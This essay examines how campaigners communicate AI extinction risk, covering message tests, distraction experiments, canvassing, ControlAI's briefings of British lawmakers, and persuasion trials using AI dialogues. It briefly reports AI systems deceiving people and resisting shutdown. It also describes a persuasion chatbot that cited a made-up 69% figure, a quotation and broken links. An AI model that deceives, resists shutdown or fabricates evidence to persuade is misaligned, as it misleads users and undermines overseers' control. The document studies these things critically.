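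Leading with present harms might work even if few recruits later come to worry about extinction, provided it attracts many more people. Suppose, for illustration, that the British index measured how many people each message would recruit. Jobs would then bring in about four times as many as extinction (58 against 14), so starting with jobs would produce more people worried about extinction if more than about a quarter of those recruits came round. But the index measures willingness, not recruits, and nobody has measured how many would come round. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to one of the two recruitment messages and asking the recruits about extinction six months later.

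A large movement with mixed motives could also end up serving other people's interests. One participant in the discussion of PauseAI relays a scenario in which AI companies set up a sham body to regulate themselves, gain it influence over which research is allowed, then block their rivals and continue their own work. Supporters who joined over jobs or copyright might be satisfied with that. PauseAI's defenders answer that a specific demand and well-informed members make such a takeover harder. But a contributor to *What is the risk level above which you’d be OK with pausing* guesses that insisting on well-informed protesters who all agree would make recruitment ten times harder.

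Working with allies can also make it harder for a campaigner to be honest. Some people who worry about extinction think the public exaggerates the damage done by data centres, and say so. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that these corrections do the movement more harm than good, because they sound like experts lecturing the uneducated. That may be true, but a campaigner who stays silent about a claim they think is false risks the distrust that Soares describes. They could avoid the problem by campaigning only on present harms they would worry about anyway.

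### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics share Bender and Hanna's view that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that told people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi designed three experiments to test whether talk of extinction has this effect. They ran them with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

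Participants were randomly assigned to see five headlines about catastrophe, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the sets would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

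The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed answers, in points on the scale given. "Unclear" marks results that might be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 (unclear) |
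| How much present harms would matter | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |
| How likely present harms are | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |

The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger June experiment. In June, every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

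*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. Her wording fits the evidence better, because the experiments show only that reading a few headlines doesn't make individuals care less about bias or job losses. Surveys of readers can't establish which risks a parliament with time for one AI bill, or a newspaper with room for one AI story, would choose to address.

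The first row of the table is directly relevant to doubts about AI's capability. Reading five headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, without any argument about how it would do so. When Hoes and Gilardi asked the same thing on a ten-point scale in June, the effect was smaller relative to the scale and might have been due to chance. The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome, so people could have given a higher answer because they had come to expect the disaster, even if their view of AI's abilities hadn't changed. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

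### What each approach does with capability doubt

Communicators who lead with present harms can avoid the question of whether AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous. A parent can want limits on companion chatbots while thinking that a chatbot will never be more than a toy. This approach lets communicators work with people who would laugh at the word "superintelligence", but it doesn't address those people's doubts, and the communicators may never learn that they have any.

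Some present harms may strengthen the doubt that AI will be powerful enough to be dangerous. Biased hiring programs and false medical answers are examples of AI doing something badly. A data centre uses the same electricity however capable its AI is, and the complaint is stronger if the AI is useless. The environment topped the British index, so the most mobilising harm may also be among the least informative about what AI can do. Job losses do depend on ability, because employers can't replace people with AI for long unless it can do at least some of the work. Attacks by AI hackers depend on ability even more clearly. A communicator who wants to raise extinction later would do better to start with harms like these.

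Starting with extinction immediately raises doubts about AI's capabilities. The listener is likely to ask first how a computer program could kill everyone, and the speaker needs a good answer. The question shows the speaker what the listener doubts, but the listener may stop listening before the answer comes. Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. That might make them less confident, but it offers no new evidence about AI, and it relies on the company executives whom conservatives in the dial tests found unconvincing.

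The critic who disagreed with him about SB 1047 had more useful advice, which was to treat a claim as obvious only if the audience does. He tells people that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff". This suggests starting with how capable AI is becoming, rather than with jobs or extinction. A listener who accepts that has a reason to take both seriously, though none of the message tests included capability as a theme.

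### Combining the two, and support for rules

Engagious recommends a script that combines the two approaches, using the Hugging Face break-in to move from present harms to future dangers. The script then covers people using AI to cause catastrophe, people using it to control others, and finally AI threatening humanity by itself. A listener who doubts that AI could ever act alone can therefore agree with most of the script before reaching the part they doubt.

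The break-in matters most for answering doubts about AI's capabilities, because it gives the most direct evidence of what AI can do. But Engagious never tested the steps in a different order, so its results don't show that starting with present harms helped. A script that opened with the break-in might have done just as well.

Participants already supported six policies before the incident was added to the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Engagious now recommends government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress doesn't, and more local say over data centres. Most of these policies would make sense for any powerful industry. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of survey answers about EU rules,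 found something similar. Even among people who saw AI mainly as an opportunity, support for regulation was linked largely to what they thought of the policies themselves, though the analysis shows only correlation.

A campaigner who wants a kill switch may therefore not need to persuade anyone that AI could take over. But people can support a rule without being willing to give up much for it. Testing and incident reports require almost no sacrifice from the public, whereas halting the development of more powerful AI would mean giving up whatever benefits it might bring. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has little reason to make that sacrifice. They might support a ban on superintelligence, since they would expect it to have no effect, but probably not the limits on chips and training that would enforce it.

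National security may be an exception. Some conservative men in Engagious's groups worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Such an agreement is among the most demanding measures sought by campaigners who warn of extinction, and these men had a reason to want one that didn't depend on believing AI could escape human control.

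## What canvassers, lobbyists and chatbots found in conversation

Unlike a message test, where everyone hears the same words, a conversation lets a communicator find out what the other person doubts and answer that. A volunteer canvassing voters in New York, a lobbyist briefing British parliamentarians and the maker of a chatbot have each described trying this with AI risk. All three wanted to persuade people, and none had a control group.

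### Voters in New York

In spring 2026 a volunteer canvassed for Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had put AI safety at the centre of his campaign for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. The volunteer had spent about 160 hours since 2020 trying to persuade voters for various campaigns, including about five shifts for Bores. Based on 2025, the volunteer had expected people to say "it's a word predictor" or "it's a bubble".

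The volunteer estimated that about 90% of voters had the full conversation about AI. The volunteer told them that "we could lose control over it", that the companies don't know how their own systems work, and that they are in an arms race with no regard for safety. Voters were happy to discuss the volunteer's own issue, whereas in earlier campaigns the volunteer had usually needed to connect the candidate to whatever the voter already cared about.

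The volunteer claimed four to eight persuasive conversations an hour. A conversation counted as persuasive if the voter took a leaflet or gave a name and zip code, and if the volunteer thought the voter had become at least 15% more likely to vote for Bores. Taking a leaflet is observable, but people sometimes do it to end a conversation, and the 15% is a guess. The voters had also stopped to read a campaign flyer beforehand, so they were more interested than the average passer-by. The doorstep survey *101 humans of new york on the risks of ai* at least recorded each person's answers.

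Canvassers may overestimate their own success. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact, and their best estimate of its average effect on which candidate people choose in a general election was zero. They found effects in primaries, where voters can't follow a party label, so the volunteer may have been working in one of the few settings where canvassing persuades.

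Bores lost in June. With most votes counted, he had 35% to Micah Lasher's 39%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. We can learn almost nothing about the conversations from this result, because Lasher had the backing of the district's long-serving congressman and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. If each shift lasted three hours and "15%" meant 15 percentage points, the volunteer's five shifts would have won Bores 9 to 18 votes.

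The campaign may also explain why voters were so ready to talk. Political groups with an interest in AI spent over $27 million on this race, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that such spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. A canvasser in a district without those adverts might still hear that AI is just a word predictor or a bubble.

People who read the volunteer's account online replied that voters who agree "we" could lose control of AI may be thinking of employers, companies and governments using it in ways ordinary people can't influence. One reader compared the volunteer to UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers worry about "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships, when the astronomers are worried that people keep believing in them. But another reader said ordinary people mostly asked whether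 AI would take their jobs and whether it would take over the world, and took the jobs question more seriously.

The volunteer answered that in politics it is enough that the astronomers and the UFO enthusiasts both want better telescopes. That's a reasonable answer for someone collecting votes, but it doesn't help establish whether voters still doubt AI's capabilities, because someone who thinks AI is crude can still fear losing control of it to a bad employer. The volunteer could have asked, "Who would be in control instead?" to find out whether a voter meant the companies or the AI.

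### Briefings for British parliamentarians

ControlAI kept better records of its lobbying in Britain. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports giving 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. Of the sample, 42% were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

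She asked parliamentarians to support a short public statement. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It also says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported the statement, and by February 2026 it had over 100 supporters.

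García Martínez begins by quoting the 2023 statement and handing over the list of signatories. If she began by saying herself that AI could cause extinction, the listener would ask "How so?", and she thinks a lobbyist lacks the standing to answer convincingly. Parliamentarians read the names and sometimes remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She then says the list surprised her too and made her ask what was driving the concern, which leads into the explanation.

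Her opening succeeded even though the argument from expert opinion came last in AI Impacts' poll, and warnings from three executives left conservatives unconvinced in the dial tests. One difference is that she uses the names to get a hearing for an argument, whereas the people in the poll read only about expert opinion. Famous names are also especially useful to parliamentarians, who may have to defend their support to colleagues and voters and can easily repeat "Geoffrey Hinton is worried."

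She also tries to start from what the listener already knows. She quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that people who fail to explain something have usually gone back one step when they needed to go back two or more. She avoids terms such as "frontier systems" and explains how developers train AI before she claims that it can scheme. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, no engineer has programmed them to do it. Many had evidently assumed that AI follows its program, and showing them a list of signatories would not have corrected this.

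When someone says "That won't happen", García Martínez advises asking why. One parliamentarian replied that if a company were building unacceptably dangerous AI, its board would stop it. García Martínez suggests then asking whether boards always work perfectly. That question is a little unfair, since people can rely on boards without thinking they are perfect. But asking why was still useful, because someone who trusts boards to prevent dangerous AI may fully accept that AI could become dangerous. Without knowing what the parliamentarian believed, García Martínez could have spent the whole meeting demonstrating AI's abilities and never addressed their actual disagreement.

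Another parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible actions early, because people find it discouraging to hear about an enormous problem they can't affect.

### What a signature shows

Parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so García Martínez gives little weight to compliments. She looks for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or a public signature. A signature is much better evidence than a nod because signing carries some risk for the signer. When ControlAI first showed its statement to some MPs and staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

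But a lawmaker could sign the statement and still doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to threaten humanity. Its sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, and the one about superintelligence describes what such systems would do, which someone can accept while thinking there is a 2% chance that anyone will ever build one. García Martínez describes a public stance as a sign that lawmakers understand the issue, care about it and want others to know, but it proves only the last of these. She does not report asking lawmakers, before or after the briefings, how capable they expected AI to become, so some signers may have agreed with her all along.

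The later signatures are also weaker evidence about the briefings than the early ones. Growth was slow until the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters. Supporters then began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. lgonza and a co-author, who disclose a conflict of interest because they belong to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI, count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 after more than 160 meetings. They put the success rate at about 48.5% among politicians who didn't already support the campaign when the meeting began. Even if all 160 meetings had been with different politicians of that kind, they would have produced only about 78 signatures, so roughly 47 people must have signed without a briefing or before it started.

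The rise from one in three to nearly one in two could mean that García Martínez got better at briefing. It could equally mean that supporters were introducing her to sympathetic colleagues, or that the news helped persuade people. She mentions sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI as outside influences.

Some signers' later actions are better evidence of what they believe. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it. Someone who thought AI could never do serious damage would have little reason to support it. But the amendment counts widespread disruption to infrastructure as an emergency, and AI could cause that without being superintelligent, so even these MPs may expect AI to be much less powerful than ControlAI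 expects.

### A chatbot that answers objections

Mikhail Samin (2025), in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, describes an attempt to automate his conversations about AI risk. When he talked with people ranging from Uber drivers to MPs' staff, he noticed that their questions usually showed what information they lacked, and he supplied it. He then built a chatbot that invites people to type in their reasons for thinking AI won't kill everyone, and answers them. He judged about a third of its replies "basically perfect".

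The chatbot asks users how helpful a reply was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". Samin and his readers discussed the scores as marks out of ten. When he announced the project, he had 24 ratings, with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46.

It's hard to say what a 5 means, because the scale runs from helpfulness at the bottom to changing one's mind at the top. A person who learned a great deal and still disagreed has no obvious place on it. At least one person gave a zero because they were already convinced. A couple of AI safety researchers gave good marks, which Samin found suspicious, since they presumably had nothing to change their minds about. He worried most that the people who rate a reply may not be typical of those who read it. People who came through his adverts gave higher ratings on average than the rest, so the score also depends on who visits.

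One visitor told the chatbot that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of six chambers loaded and ought to stop. The chatbot kept trying to persuade the visitor that all six were loaded. The visitor already agreed about what to do, so a sensible canvasser would have moved on to someone else.

The forum user titotal found a more serious fault. The chatbot had cited a 69% figure and a quotation from a survey paper that contained neither, and had given links that didn't work. titotal called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin replied that the page carries a warning about invented links, that nearly all the chatbot's conversations are about arguments rather than surveys, and that the chatbot had told titotal that most machine learning researchers don't think doom is more likely than not. He objected in particular to the suggestion that anyone had programmed it to fabricate figures.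 Another reader pointed out that titotal had not suggested this.

Samin has a fair case against the word "lying", but his defence doesn't help the person who believes the false figure or the sceptic who checks it. Someone who already thinks that AI makes things up will have just seen an AI do so while arguing that AI is dangerously capable.

Another reader asked whether the same method would work for false beliefs, such as the supposed dangers of vaccines. Samin answered that the method depends on being right. But he kept the chatbot's instructions private because he feared someone could change them to argue for anything.

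### Trials of AI dialogues

Psychologists have tested this kind of chatbot properly, but on a different subject. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered the evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

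*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why it worked in two more experiments with 2,193 Americans. Participants named a theory they found convincing, explained why, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to different versions of the conversation.

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
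|---|---|---|
| First | Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| First | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| First | Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
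| Second | Dialogue about something else | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the version without evidence did clearly worse than the standard dialogue. In that version, the AI talked about feelings and told stories. It built as much rapport as the standard version but averaged less than one specific fact per conversation. The first experiment could detect only large differences, so friendliness or a warning may still make a modest difference. A single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might do as well as the AI if they could produce comparable evidence.

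Some evidence suggests that warnings do matter. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes studies in which some participants saw a general warning before an AI tried to shift their views and others saw none. As its title indicates, the warning helped people resist. Communicators should still admit what they are trying to do, even if it makes them somewhat less persuasive.

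The reader who asked about false beliefs was right to worry. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for it or against it. With ordinary GPT-4o, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, arguing for the theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against it lowered belief by 11.0. So a persuasive chatbot may be wrong, and even accurate facts can push people somewhat towards a false belief if someone selects them for that purpose. Samin is sensible to insist on valid arguments, but high ratings wouldn't prove that the arguments were valid.

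Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of AI dialogues about existential risk. The closest is probably *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), in which 4,088 Americans talked to one of six AI models about public policy or, in the control group, about travel. Half of the twelve policy topics were about chatbots, for example how human they should seem. Of those who discussed chatbot policy, 44% said the conversation had changed their views. But someone can change their mind about how a chatbot should behave without thinking about how capable AI will become. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed heard about extinction, with counterarguments, and people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. But the audience listened as a crowd, so only some of them can have had their own objection answered.

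The results of the conspiracy trials may not carry over to doubts about AI. Conspiracy theories are mostly about past events, so a chatbot can cite evidence against them. It can tell someone who doubts the moon landings that a rod held out the flag, but no record exists of what AI will do in 2040. Presenting evidence should suit people whose doubt rests on a belief about the present, such as that AI has never produced anything new or that progress has stopped. It is less useful for someone who knows the facts but draws a different prediction from them, and who may turn out to be right.

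### Whether listening helps persuasion

One of Samin's readers thought he seemed too eager to convince people on his site. The reader recommended something closer to motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the counsellor asks about a person's views and draws out their own reasons for change. Canvassers use a similar technique called deep canvassing, which relies on long, non-judgemental conversations and has changed some people's attitudes for months.

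*Listen for a change* (2025) tested whether listening is what persuades people. Professional canvassers talked with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration in video calls of about ten minutes. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy, and the effect lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the subject more carefully, but the story worked just as well without it.

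This is good evidence that warmth by itself is unlikely to change minds. But communicators also listen to find out which reply to give, and the experiment didn't test whether that helps, because the canvassers' story didn't depend on what the other person had said. The conspiracy trials don't settle the question either, because every participant explained their reasons before hearing from the AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gives some reason to doubt that tailoring the reply helps much, because personalising the arguments mattered far less in that experiment than how developers had trained and instructed the model.

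### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a woman at a street stall tells a volunteer that AI will never be that capable. The volunteer asks what she thinks it will never manage. She says that it only copies what people have written, and that last week it gave her the wrong train time. These are separate objections, so the volunteer asks whether she would worry about AI if it stopped making mistakes like that. She says no, because it would still only be copying, so the volunteer knows not to spend time on error rates.

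García Martínez and Samin both recommend, from long experience, finding out why someone objects before replying. No experiment has compared asking with not asking. The argument for asking is mainly logical, since answering an objection that someone doesn't hold gives them no reason to change their mind.

Next, the volunteer concedes that developers first train these systems to predict human writing, and that the best of them still make things up. Judging by the evidence about listening, this may make her like the volunteer more without making her easier to persuade. The better reason to say it is that it's correct, and it also means that the next mistake she sees won't discredit everything else the volunteer told her.

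The volunteer then tells her that an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture in May 2026, which she can check. This directly answers the claim about copying, because there was no existing disproof to copy. It doesn't show that AI could defeat humanity, and the volunteer shouldn't pretend that it does. If she says that mathematics is unusually well suited to computers, the volunteer should admit that she has a point.

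The volunteer could use different facts to answer other doubts. They could cite the growth in METR's time horizons since March 2025 to someone who thinks progress has stopped. Someone who thinks software can't do anything in the real world could look up the Hugging Face break-in.

A fact used in conversation has to be accurate, because the listener can check it on their phone. In its advice on the science fiction objection, ControlAI suggests quoting Thomas Watson of IBM, who supposedly predicted in 1943 that the world would need about five computers. There's no good evidence that he ever said it, and a sceptic could find that out in under a minute.

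Giving evidence has the strongest support of any step, though that support comes from studies of conspiracy theories and politics. Those studies don't support giving only one fact. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, even the brief version of the AI made about 18 factual claims per conversation, and the standard version made 26. The limit of one fact is purely practical, since that is what a person can say on a pavement and a stranger can remember.

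Finally, the volunteer asks what she would want in place if she turned out to be wrong. She might say that somebody should test these systems before companies release them, or that there should be a way to switch them off. Her answer would show that she can accept a precaution against something she doesn't expect, so the volunteer shouldn't record it as a changed mind. The only support for this question is the New York survey researcher's impression that people who thought superhuman AI impossible became worried when asked to suppose that it wasn't.

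The volunteer could test whether the fact had any effect by asking her, at the start and end of the conversation, how likely AI is ever to outdo human experts at nearly all mental work. A group of volunteers could also toss a coin before each conversation to choose between a fact that answers the person's doubt and one about something else. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,130 conversations if answers vary as much as assumed in the earlier example. At four to eight conversations an hour, the volunteers would need about 140 to 280 hours on the street. The New York volunteer has already spent 160 hours.
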